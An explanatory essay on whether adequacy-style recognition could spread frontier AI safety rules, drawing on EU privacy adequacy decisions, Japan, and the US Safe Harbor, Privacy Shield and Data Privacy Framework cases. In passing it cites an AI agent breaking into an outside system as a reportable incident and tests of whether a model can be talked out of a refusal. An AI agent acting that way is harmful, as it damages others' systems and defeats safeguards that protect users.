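# Could mutual recognition spread frontier AI safety rules the way adequacy decisions spread privacy law?

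## What recognising foreign rules means, and which AI rules would have to travel

An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further safeguards. Japan has one, so a retailer in Paris can send its customer records to a contractor in Tokyo without adding special privacy clauses to the contract or finding another legal basis for the transfer. Many countries have passed privacy laws that resemble Europe's, and the hope of easier access to European data is one of several possible reasons.

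A health ministry in a country where no company builds leading AI models might buy access to a US model to provide an assistant for its clinics. Nobody would check beforehand whether the country has AI rules, and quite possibly it has none. Could something like an adequacy decision give such a country a reason to adopt them, particularly rules on computing power, model testing and incident reporting?

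In 2026 it became harder to argue that nobody withholds AI models and so nobody can offer access to them in return for a law. The Trump administration ordered the US developer Anthropic to disable its latest models, Mythos and Fable (Aldane, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*). In June it let more than 100 companies and institutions have Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, have also discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Choosing customers for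 particular models is still very different from applying a standing test to a country's laws.

### Forms of recognition

Adequacy is unilateral recognition. The Commission's assessment under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changes nothing in EU law, as Saluste (2025) points out in *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*. The other country, however, may have to amend its statutes or give its regulator new tasks to make its protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Of the fifteen jurisdictions with a decision in April 2025, Saluste counted eleven, including Japan and the United Kingdom, whose own laws could make the recognition mutual. The other four, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States, had not extended comparable recognition to the EU.

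Strictly speaking, mutual recognition means that two or more governments each accept the other's rules, tests or certificates as satisfying their own. Which of these they accept matters a great deal. Australia and New Zealand accept each other's rules for most goods, so a shop in Auckland can sell a toaster that can lawfully be sold in Sydney. Governments rarely accept each other's rules in this way. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples, the Australia–New Zealand arrangement and the EU's internal market. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration and shared institutions.

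Most agreements called mutual recognition agreements cover only conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product or system meets a rule. The same study counted more than 130 of these. Under such an agreement, an American laboratory can test a radio transmitter against European requirements and European authorities will accept the certificate, but neither side changes its requirements. Even these limited agreements often disappoint. The United States and the EU signed one for six sectors in 1998, but by 2016 only two sectors were operating, with about a fifth of the expected trade. Agreeing to accept foreign AI tests also would not give a government an AI law, because the tests have to satisfy a requirement that the government already has.

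Unilateral reliance means that one government accepts another's rules or test results without asking for anything in return. Colombia has no EU adequacy decision, yet its own law treats the EU, and every country the EU has found adequate, as adequate. A small state with few specialists might find this approach attractive for AI. In *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that co-operation comes more easily between economies of different sizes, where it is obvious who makes the rules and who takes them.

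An equivalence clause applies to firms instead of countries. It treats a firm that obeys a comparable rule elsewhere as obeying the local one. California's frontier AI law has such a clause for incident reports, so a developer can follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's.

Harmonisation turns two differing standards into one, whereas equivalence keeps both and treats them as the same, as the consumer coalition TACD defined the terms in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001). The GDPR is an example of harmonisation, since it replaced the privacy laws of the EU's member states with a single text.

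Finally, a government can regulate foreign firms without recognising their home country's rules. An extraterritorial rule binds foreign firms because they serve the local market, whatever the law says at home. For example, an online shop in Nairobi that sells to customers in Lyon has to follow the GDPR when it handles those customers' data. A government can regulate foreign AI developers the same way, and if this works, it has less need for their home countries to have AI laws.

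### How laws spread, and the Brussels effect

A country's law can resemble European law without adequacy having caused the resemblance. The standard account of how policies spread is *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which examines why so many countries privatised industries, opened their capital markets and became democracies within a generation. It compares four mechanisms (coercion, competition, learning and emulation) with the null hypothesis that each government decided independently, for domestic reasons.

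Coercion in their sense ranges from military threats to changes in another country's costs and benefits. Only the mild end matters for privacy law, and "material incentive" is a better name for it, the term Zhang (2025) uses in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, a study of data law in Japan and Singapore. A powerful government offers something, or threatens to take something away, and the weaker one changes its law. To show that this happened, one has to show that the powerful government wanted the law and had a channel of influence, and that the countries that adopted the law depended on what it was offering.

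Trade pressure, which Simmons and colleagues call competition, comes from rivals. For example, a country with a large call-centre industry passes a privacy law because a rival has passed one and may take its customers. Evidence of this pressure would be competitors adopting laws soon after one another. A study in the Simmons collection found this pattern for bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign once their closest competitors had, while a shared region, language or colonial history made no detectable difference.

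Learning happens when governments see evidence that a policy worked for an early adopter and follow it. Emulation is copying a foreign law because it is the respected model, without a material reward, and it can happen even where the copy has little effect. Simmons and colleagues cite developing countries that ratified treaties on welfare rights without the money to carry them out. Zhang adds a fifth mechanism, socialisation, in which officials absorb foreign norms through years of meetings and dialogue.

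These routes are hard to separate in practice. An adequacy decision can work through two of them at once, because it rewards the country that gets it and worries that country's competitors. A minister who copies the GDPR may also have several motives and mention only the one that sounds best.

The "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in 2012, is the spread of EU rules abroad in two forms. In the de facto form, firms apply the EU rule worldwide because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product, while in the de jure form, foreign governments copy the rule into their own law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites Apple's and Google's worldwide use of GDPR standards as an example of the de facto form and Brazil's data protection law as an example of the de jure form. However, the de jure effect is an outcome that any of the five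 routes, from material incentive to socialisation, could have produced.

The de facto effect requires a large market with a capable regulator. Firms must also be unable to leave easily (Bradford's "inelasticity") and find it costly to separate their European business from the rest ("non-divisibility"). Researchers dispute how far AI meets these conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, considered both forms of the effect before the EU had passed its AI law, and Crum counts them among the more confident forecasters. Crum is doubtful because AI brings deep uncertainty, whereas privacy law had well-specified risks and long precedent. He therefore expects regulators to borrow from one another in several directions. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that governments are less willing to follow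 Brussels because they now want national models and national control of data.

Some kinds of rules are probably easier than others for a firm to follow in one market only. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and is unlikely to train a second one with different safety procedures for Europe. It can much more easily delay a European launch or switch off a feature there. Duties on training should therefore spread further through firms' own choices than duties on product features.

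### The rules that would have to travel

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its maker is a frontier developer. Today's frontier developers are from the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and China (DeepSeek, among others). An importing country uses frontier models but has no frontier developer of its own. The EU's members are therefore importers, whereas in privacy they held the data that others wanted.

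Compute rules concern the computation that goes into AI. Their unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form that allows fractions. (Chip makers use the similar-looking FLOP/s for speed.) A common approximation for the computation C that training a language model takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each parameter and token, about two operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text thus takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 29 days.

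A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply; the EU's main one is 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers like thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The measure is crude because better methods get more capability out of the same computation. Other compute rules make firms report large training runs or data centres to a government, or attach conditions to the sale of advanced chips. An importing country has no frontier training runs of its own, so a copied threshold would apply only to foreign developers, if it applied to anyone. But the country may well host data centres and buy chips, and compute rules could apply to those.

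Evaluation rules require structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A test might measure whether a model helps a novice break into a computer network, or whether users can talk it out of a refusal. The tester may be the developer, a private firm or a safety institute, which is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Such rules do not always last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 emphasised the reporting of safety tests, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Mok recounts. For an importing country the difficulty is getting access, because useful tests can require versions of a model that are never released to the public. Singapore approached Anthropic directly and signed a memorandum with it on AI safety and model evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic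 opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. That agreement is between a government and a company, and does not involve recognising another country's law.

Incident-reporting rules require a developer, and sometimes a customer, to tell an authority when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. Reportable incidents include an AI agent breaking into an outside system or a thief copying a model's parameters. An importing country can contribute information of its own, because the harm may occur in its hospitals or banks and its officials may hear of it first. However, a developer abroad will usually hold the records that explain the failure.

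### Five questions for comparing the cases

The cases differ in subject, age and legal form. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What does the law block by default? The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, so an adequacy decision lifts a real burden. If a ministry can already buy the model it wants, recognition lifts nothing. Buyers can create blocks as well: the Swedish government has blocked ChatGPT and Claude, as reported in Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026).

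2. Who gains when a country passes the test? Companies that handle European data save legal costs, which gives them a motive to lobby their own government for a privacy law. With AI the saving might go mainly to a foreign developer that has fewer regimes to satisfy, and it has no vote in the importing country.

3. Who judges? It could be a single authority such as the Commission, a group of governments, a technical body or a private firm. A judge with commercial or diplomatic interests in the result may be lenient towards large partners.

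4. What can the judge check? The Commission can read a statute and look at whether a regulator is independent. The behaviour of a model is harder to inspect, and Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* complains of how little anyone can see of the way the AI systems in public services store and process data.

5. What happens to a country that fails? Under the GDPR its firms can still receive European data through standard contract clauses, so failure costs them money and time but seldom the whole trade. A country that lost access to frontier models, or to the chips that run them, could lose far more, and whoever controlled that access might hesitate to cut off an ally or a good customer.

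## The European adequacy test, and how Japan passed it

An adequacy decision lifts the restriction in Article 44 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which allows a company to send personal data outside the EU only if it meets the conditions in the regulation's chapter on transfers. Those conditions also apply when the data is passed on again, for example if a Paris retailer's contractor in Tokyo sends customer records to a call centre in Manila.

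European governments have worried since the 1970s that companies would escape strict privacy rules by processing data abroad. Data crosses borders easily, so rules that stopped at the border would achieve little. Regulators can therefore block data exports to countries that protect data poorly, a power that *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) calls a "data embargo power".

### Sending data without a decision

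Most companies that export data to a country without an adequacy decision rely on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written and which exporter and importer both sign. The two parties cannot alter the wording, and it does not suit every kind of transfer. A multinational can instead write binding corporate rules for its whole group, but a European data protection authority has to approve them. Schwartz cites a warning that the process is slow and too costly for all but large firms.

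Article 49 of the GDPR adds exceptions for particular situations. A travel agent in Madrid can send a guest's name to a hotel in Bali because the booking requires it, and a patient can consent to a transfer after hearing about the risks. These exceptions are of little use to a company that sends its whole customer database abroad every night.

Under a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, an exporter that relies on contract clauses must also check whether law and practice in the destination country would undermine the contract, for instance by letting intelligence agencies read the data. *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* (Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan, 2025) explains that this "transfer impact assessment" uses the same factors that the Commission applies to whole countries. A small software company in Lisbon that hires a contractor in Hanoi may therefore need an opinion on Vietnamese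 surveillance law. If law or practice there would undermine the contract, the clauses alone will not make the transfer lawful.

An adequacy decision removes all of this work, although the rest of the GDPR still applies to the exporter. Saluste (2021), in *Adequacy decisions*, illustrates this with two invented companies. Looq collects data from about 500 other firms and is based in a country without a decision, so it had to renegotiate 500 contracts when the GDPR arrived. Bel does similar work in an adequate country and had nothing to renegotiate. A decision helps every firm it covers, including those too small to employ a privacy lawyer, whereas contract clauses help only the firms that sign them. This gives a government a reason to seek a decision for its whole economy.

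### What the Commission examines

Article 45 requires the Commission to consider more than a country's privacy statute. The Commission looks at the rule of law, respect for human rights, and whether police, military and intelligence agencies can access personal data, and how. It must also consider how the country applies its laws, what its courts have decided, and whether people whose data has left Europe can enforce any rights there. The country also needs an effective, independent regulator with adequate powers. The Commission takes account of the country's international commitments too, particularly treaties on data protection.

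Before 1995, many EU countries demanded "equivalent protection" from any country that received their data. The Data Protection Directive of that year, the GDPR's predecessor, kept equivalence for transfers between EU members but required only "adequate" protection elsewhere, which Schwartz describes as a compromise. Two decades later, the Court of Justice narrowed the difference by holding that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, and that the Commission must verify this in practice as well as on paper. The GDPR's preamble, reproduced in *GDPR Recitals*, now also uses the phrase "essentially equivalent".

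Since 1998 Europe's data protection authorities have maintained a working document that turns the adequacy standard into a list of criteria. The document sets no passing score, so somebody still has to judge, for example, whether a weak rule on sensitive data matters if the regulator is strong.

### From first talks to repeal

The formal procedure has four steps, which the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* lists:

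1. The Commission proposes a decision.
2. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities and its data protection supervisor, gives an opinion.
3. Representatives of the member states approve the draft.
4. The Commission adopts it.

Brazil's case took less than five months. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*, the Commission opened the procedure on 5 September 2025, the board gave its opinion on 4 November, and the Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. It took effect two days later.

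Much of the work happens before the board or the member states have a formal say. Officials tell a foreign government what its law lacks, in talks that can last for years and usually end in an "agreement in principle". The board's opinion does not bind the Commission. The member states' committee can block a decision but apparently cannot amend it, and Lynskey and colleagues found that it had never blocked one. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision, but only on the ground that it exceeds the Commission's powers.

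The Commission must then monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection falls below the standard, Article 45 requires it to repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary and to consult the country about a remedy. Repeal does not make earlier transfers unlawful, and exporters can go back to contract clauses.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. By Saluste's 2021 count, it had adopted fifteen decisions under the 1995 directive, and four of those were no longer in force. The Court of Justice had annulled three decisions on the United States, and one on Canadian air passenger data had expired. The Commission itself had repealed none, so a country that weakens its data protection has had more to fear from a lawsuit than from a Commission review.

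The reviews have also been late and lenient. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, but the Commission did not report on the eleven surviving decisions until January 2024, when it found all eleven countries and territories still adequate. Lynskey and colleagues compared its findings with the experts' earlier complaints. In 2001 the experts had urged Canada to give special protection to sensitive data, such as health records. In 2024 the Commission could cite only some regulatory interpretation of which data count as sensitive. The experts had also wanted contracts or similar safeguards when Canadian firms passed European data on to other countries, but Canada still required only transparency.

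### Which countries have passed

As of early December 2026, sixteen countries and territories have adequacy decisions, along with one international organisation.

| Recipient | Decision | Scope and later history |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra, Argentina, Canada, Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | Under the 1995 directive | The Commission confirmed all eleven in January 2024; Canada's covers only commercial organisations |
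| Japan | January 2019 | First review report in April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | June 2021 | Renewed in December 2025; a second decision covers law enforcement data |
| South Korea | December 2021 | First review report in July 2026 |
| United States | July 2023 | Covers only companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework |
| European Patent Organisation | July 2025 | The first international organisation with a decision, as the EPO announced |
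| Brazil | January 2026 | Excludes transfers made solely for public security and similar purposes |

Saluste counted fifteen countries that had held adequacy talks by January 2021, and all but Australia and Monaco had obtained a decision. The test may still be hard to pass, because governments that expect to fail have little reason to apply, and the count leaves out countries that never tried.

A country can loosen its privacy rules after passing the test, as the United Kingdom did. Its 2021 adequacy decisions were due to expire, but in June 2025 the Commission extended them to 27 December of that year. Meanwhile, the British Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which loosened several rules. For example, the maker of a smart doorbell can now justify processing footage as necessary for catching offenders without weighing that purpose against the interests of the people filmed,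 a step the GDPR requires. Lynskey and colleagues doubted that this change was compatible with the Court of Justice's case law.

The Commission disagreed. It reviewed the new act in its draft decision, found British law still essentially equivalent, and proposed a six-year renewal, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU proposes renewal of UK data protection ‘adequacy’ decisions*. It adopted the renewals on 19 December 2025, eight days before the old decisions would have lapsed. Adequacy evidently leaves a country some room to depart from the European text. The expiry date forced the Commission to make a fresh decision soon after the law changed.

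Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, counted sixteen decisions before Brazil's, which brought the total to seventeen. Brazil adopted a matching decision on the EU, and the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath and Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior* (2026) says each side recognises the other's system as equivalent.

Kenya may be next. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 Kenya and the Commission announced the end of two years of technical talks, though both still have to complete their formal procedures. Kenya would be the first African country with a mutual arrangement of this kind. It hopes to attract more outsourcing work for its firms, such as handling European companies' customer records, through a change that its own government can bring about.

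### Trade gains and trade pressure

Saluste's example shows where the savings come from but not how large they are for a whole economy. Officials and commentators often quote the number of consumers in the area instead. The EU and Brazil together have about 670 million, according to eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, but that figure does not measure additional sales.

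An economist could estimate an adequacy decision's effect on digital trade by comparing a country's trade with the EU before and after the decision, using similar countries without one as a control. The results would be hard to interpret because adequacy decisions often coincide with trade agreements. The EU signed its agreements with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that includes Brazil, nine days before it adopted the Brazil decision. If Brazilian software exports rise in 2027, either the agreements or the decision could be the cause. Countries that already sell many digital services to Europe also have the most reason to apply, and their exports might have grown without a decision.

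An adequacy decision may bring a smaller gain than the ceremony around it suggests. MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* points out that companies were already moving data between Brazil and the EU under contract clauses and similar instruments. Adequacy made these transfers cheaper and simpler. Some other transfers probably never happened because the paperwork was too expensive, and an estimate of the gain would need to find them.

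Trade also affects who passes. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025) examines successful and unsuccessful applications under both the directive and the GDPR. It concludes that the Commission considered trade in the past and therefore adopted some decisions that fell short of EU standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but the study finds that the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

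Independent experts have lost influence over the same period. Lynskey and colleagues examined fifteen decisions, eleven from before the GDPR and four under it, and the experts' opinions on each. Under the old directive, a working party of data protection authorities dealt with foreign governments directly. When Israel applied, for instance, the experts wrote to its authorities about points that needed reform, received a long report in reply and asked further questions. The Commission now gathers the information itself and passes it to the board.

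The board also tends to receive the file late. In March 2022 President Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement in principle on data transfers. The board gave its opinion eleven months later, by which time a refusal would have embarrassed both leaders, so it had little opportunity to change the outcome. An earlier opinion might not have changed the outcome either, since the Commission could have ignored it.

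Schwartz views the Commission's flexibility more favorably. He argues that the EU negotiates with each country and accepts different ways of meeting its standard, which makes European privacy law easier for others to adopt. Both readings fit much of the same evidence. They differ on whether a particular concession respects another legal tradition or lowers the standard. Canada's unrepaired gaps look more like a lowered standard.

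### Japan's law before and after

Japan passed its Act on the Protection of Personal Information in 2003, long before the EU found its privacy protection adequate. The Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf thought the act so weak that he titled his 2014 chapter on Japan "The Illusion of Protection". As Schwartz recounts, Greenleaf objected that the act covered only part of the private sector, had exceptions that companies could easily exploit, lacked special rules for sensitive information, and did little to restrict data exports. He also found no evidence that anybody enforced it.

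The Japanese parliament amended the act extensively in 2015, and the changes took full effect in 2017. They gave individuals stronger rights, restricted data sharing with third parties, widened protection of sensitive data and increased the enforcement powers of the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. They applied to everyone's data, so Japanese customers benefited as well as European ones.

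The amended act also borrowed Europe's restriction on exporting personal data. A Japanese company could now send data abroad only if the person specifically consented, Japan considered the destination country's protection equivalent, or the recipient took precautions set by the regulator.

Negotiations with the EU began in January 2017, after Japan's parliament had passed the 2015 amendments. Japan may have written them with adequacy in mind, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Schwartz gives considerable weight to the appeal of European privacy ideas and to how easy it is to copy a single, general privacy law. Material incentive and emulation are therefore both plausible explanations for the 2015 reform.

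To close the remaining gaps, the Japanese regulator issued Supplementary Rules, which bind companies as legislation does but protect only personal data from the EU. For example, the GDPR treats trade union membership as sensitive, but the Japanese act did not. Under the rules, a Japanese company must take special care with a record of a German employee's union membership that it receives from Germany, but not with the same information collected from a Japanese employee in Osaka. The same distinction applies to information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation.

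Japanese law also allowed a company to call data "anonymously processed" even if somebody could still work out whom it described, but for European data, the company must make identification impossible for anyone. This includes deleting information about how it anonymized the data. Other supplementary rules cover people's access to their data, the purposes for which a company may use data it has received, and onward transfers from Japan to other countries.

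Japan applied these rules only to European data, which is good evidence that it adopted them to obtain an adequacy decision. If it had adopted them because it admired them, it would have had little reason to withhold them from its own citizens. The case also shows how narrow the effect of a recognition test can be, because Japan satisfied the EU without raising all of its domestic law to the European level. A country that imports AI models might respond to an AI test in the same way, with careful rules for the foreign models it wants and few rules for any others.

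In an annex to the decision, Japan's government also pledged that criminal investigators and security services would use personal data only as far as their specific duties required and on the basis of specific threats. The annex describes who supervises them. This part of the decision depended on explanations and promises, which a foreign official can check less easily than the text of a company's privacy rules.

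### The paired decisions of January 2019

The EU and Japan reached agreement in principle in July 2018, and the Commission published its draft decision in September. The EDPB gave its opinion in December. Schwartz describes the opinion as approval, but Lynskey and colleagues quote its statement that "a number of concerns" remained and that the Commission should clarify several points. Greenleaf was harsher. Saluste's 2021 paper reports his argument that the decision ignored the GDPR's explicit requirements for enforceable individual rights and effective redress in court. The Commission adopted the decision on 23 January 2019.

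In return, Japan declared the EU's protection adequate, whereas earlier adequacy decisions had covered only data leaving Europe. A Japanese insurer could now send customer files to Frankfurt without asking every customer for consent or arranging special precautions with the recipient. Japan could offer this because its 2015 amendments had created a restriction that it could lift. A country that lets all data leave freely has no comparable concession to make, nor would a country that places no conditions on foreign AI models.

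The adequacy talks ran alongside trade negotiations. On 17 July 2018, the day they announced the end of the adequacy talks, the EU and Japan signed an Economic Partnership Agreement that covered more than 600 million people and removed more than 90 per cent of tariffs on EU exports to Japan. The data decision remained a separate legal act with its own criteria. Schwartz considers the pairing a sensible way to align trade policy with privacy. The pairing also meant that refusing Japan an adequacy decision would have spoiled a much larger diplomatic success.

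The Commission had promised a first review within two years of the decision's entry into force, but it did not publish the report until April 2023, more than four years after adopting the decision.

### South Korea

South Korea obtained its decision in December 2021, after a similar combination of general reform and specific assurances. According to Recording Law's *EU Adequacy Decisions* (2026), it strengthened its Personal Information Protection Act in 2020 and then made further commitments about police and security agencies' access to data. Unlike Japan, South Korea did not recognise the EU in return, so reciprocity was evidently not a condition.

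On 23 July 2026, the Commission reported on its first review of the decision. The EDPB, which had no formal role in the 2024 review of the eleven older decisions, adopted a statement on this review in November. The statement mainly assesses changes to South Korean data protection law, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL).

### What trade law requires of a government that chooses

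The EU recognises Japan's privacy rules but refuses to recognise Australia's, though both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) normally forbids a government to treat service companies from one member worse than those from another. But Article VII allows a government to recognise another country's standards, either by agreement or on its own initiative, without recognising every country's.

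A WTO member that recognises another country's standards must give other interested members a chance to negotiate a comparable arrangement or to show that their own standards deserve recognition. It must also notify the WTO, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. Since the EU has recognised Japan, it would have to consider Indonesia's case seriously, but it could still refuse if Indonesia's regulator lacked independence.

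Lawyers disagree about whether Article VII covers adequacy at all. Saluste argues in a 2025 article that it does, because an adequacy decision automatically authorises a country's service companies to receive European data. Neha Mishra, another trade scholar, considers Article VII relevant only to the arrangement with the United States, in which companies certify that they comply. No WTO dispute has settled the matter, and by April 2025 neither the EU nor any other government had notified the WTO of an adequacy decision. If a country did complain, the EU could invoke the treaty's exception for measures that protect privacy, as long as it had not applied its test arbitrarily.

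That proviso could cause trouble. Commission officials told Saluste in interviews that when a country's domestic law is not enough, they can base an adequacy decision on that law combined with other tools, such as contract clauses. They had discussed this option only with governments already in talks. An excluded country could reasonably complain that it never learned of an option open to others.

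A government that eased access to frontier models based on the laws of each customer's country might well face the same duties, because companies usually sell that access as an online service. If so, it would have to hear every WTO member that asked for recognition, including those it did not want to supply, unless it could rely on the treaty's national security exception.

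## The United States: access to European data without a general privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate statutes cover medical records, credit reports, children's data online and a few other fields, and many states have added their own laws. Even so, the European Commission has found American protection adequate three times, under Safe Harbor (2000), Privacy Shield (2016) and the Data Privacy Framework (2023). Each finding was limited to companies that promised to follow a list of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. The Data Privacy Framework is still in force, though an appeal against it is pending.

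### How a company certifies itself

Suppose a payroll company in Ohio wants European customers. To join the framework, it adopts the principles, which resemble a short version of European privacy law. It must tell people what it collects and why, let them see and correct their records, and take some responsibility for data it passes on. It commits to the principles in its public privacy policy and names an independent body to hear complaints. It then certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it complies, and does so again every year. Once the department has added the company to its public list, which requires no inspection of the company's systems, a factory in Lyon can send it staff records without contract clauses.

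Companies join voluntarily, but their promise is enforceable. US law bans deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its published privacy policy. Few complaints should reach the FTC, because other steps come first. The company has to respond to the complaint, the independent body can resolve it, and binding arbitration is also available. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, described these steps at a conference covered in Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

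Only companies that the FTC or the Department of Transportation can police may join the framework. This leaves out banks, most insurers, most charities, and telephone companies in their role as carriers. A New York bank that needs customer files from its Frankfurt branch has to use contract clauses or binding corporate rules, however good its privacy practices are. By November 2026 the framework had more than 3,700 participants.

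### Schrems I and the end of Safe Harbor

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from technology companies. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection authority because Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent his data to servers in the United States. The authority rejected the complaint, in part because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate.

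The Court of Justice invalidated the Safe Harbor decision on 6 October 2015. It objected that the Commission had examined only the scheme and had never found that US laws or international commitments protected data well enough. Safe Harbor bound companies but not government agencies, and a company had to set aside the scheme's privacy principles if an intelligence agency demanded data. Europeans also had no legal means of seeing, correcting or erasing the data that agencies held about them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid*, press release, 2015).

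The judgment also requires national data protection authorities to investigate complaints even if the Commission has declared the destination adequate, and allows them to take their doubts to a national court. Only the Court of Justice can annul an adequacy decision, but a single customer's complaint can now lead to a case there.

Companies that relied on Safe Harbor lost their legal basis for transfers that day. Europe's data protection authorities said they would take no enforcement action before the end of January 2016, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Invalidates Safe Harbour Regime Governing Transfers of Personal Data*. That gave companies less than four months to sign contract clauses or find another solution.

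### Schrems II and the end of Privacy Shield

Privacy Shield, which the Commission approved in July 2016, kept self-certification and added an Ombudsperson in the US State Department to whom Europeans could complain about surveillance. Schrems had meanwhile rewritten his complaint to challenge the contract clauses that Facebook was now using. The Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which also ruled on Privacy Shield.

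On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary. It found that, for some programmes, US law set no apparent limits and gave foreign targets no guarantees. Where rules did exist, Europeans could not enforce them in court. The Ombudsperson did not solve this problem, because the office lacked guarantees of independence and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders (*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020).

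The Court of Justice of the European Union declined to keep Privacy Shield in effect for a transitional period, reasoning that the GDPR's exceptions for particular situations prevented a legal vacuum. A week later, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis told its clients in *Court of Justice of European Union Invalidates EU-US Privacy Shield* (2020) that transfers relying on Privacy Shield had become illegal.

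Companies could still use contract clauses to export data, but they now had to complete a transfer impact assessment. For transfers to the United States, this meant studying the same surveillance laws that had just led to Privacy Shield's invalidation. New paperwork, which a company could prepare in a few weeks, did not limit the National Security Agency's powers.

### A review court without an act of Congress

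American officials then had to give Europeans an independent body with power over the intelligence agencies. The ordinary federal courts were the obvious choice, but a plaintiff there must show a concrete injury, which many people could not do in a privacy case, according to Christakis, Propp and Swire in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Congress could have created a special court, but that would almost certainly have led to litigation over the president's power to remove its judges.

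President Biden instead issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. The order limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and it set up a Data Protection Review Court together with a Justice Department regulation. A person in the EU who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through their national data protection authority. An official in the US intelligence community investigates first, and the complainant can then ask the court to review the case. The court examines classified material and can issue binding orders. The complainant learns only that the process is complete and that any violation has been dealt with, not whether there was any surveillance.

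The review court's judges come from outside the executive branch and serve fixed, renewable terms. The attorney general may not supervise their daily work and may remove them only for causes such as misconduct. These safeguards all depend on the principle in US case law that the executive must obey its own regulations until it repeals them.

The order also includes a small American recognition test. Only people from "qualifying states" can use the complaints process, and the attorney general decides which states qualify, partly by considering how their laws protect Americans' data from those states' intelligence agencies. The EU and the other European Economic Area countries qualify.

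### Latombe

The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023, against the European Parliament's non-binding advice. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU court below the Court of Justice, to annul it. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

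The General Court rejected the whole challenge on 3 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. It looked at the protections around the judges and gave less weight to whether their court was created by executive order or by statute. Companies could therefore continue as before. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had still not ruled in November 2026. Microsoft has received permission to join the case on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

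The General Court judged the facts as they stood in 2023, but several of the American institutions that the Commission relied on have changed since then.

### The American oversight bodies in December 2026

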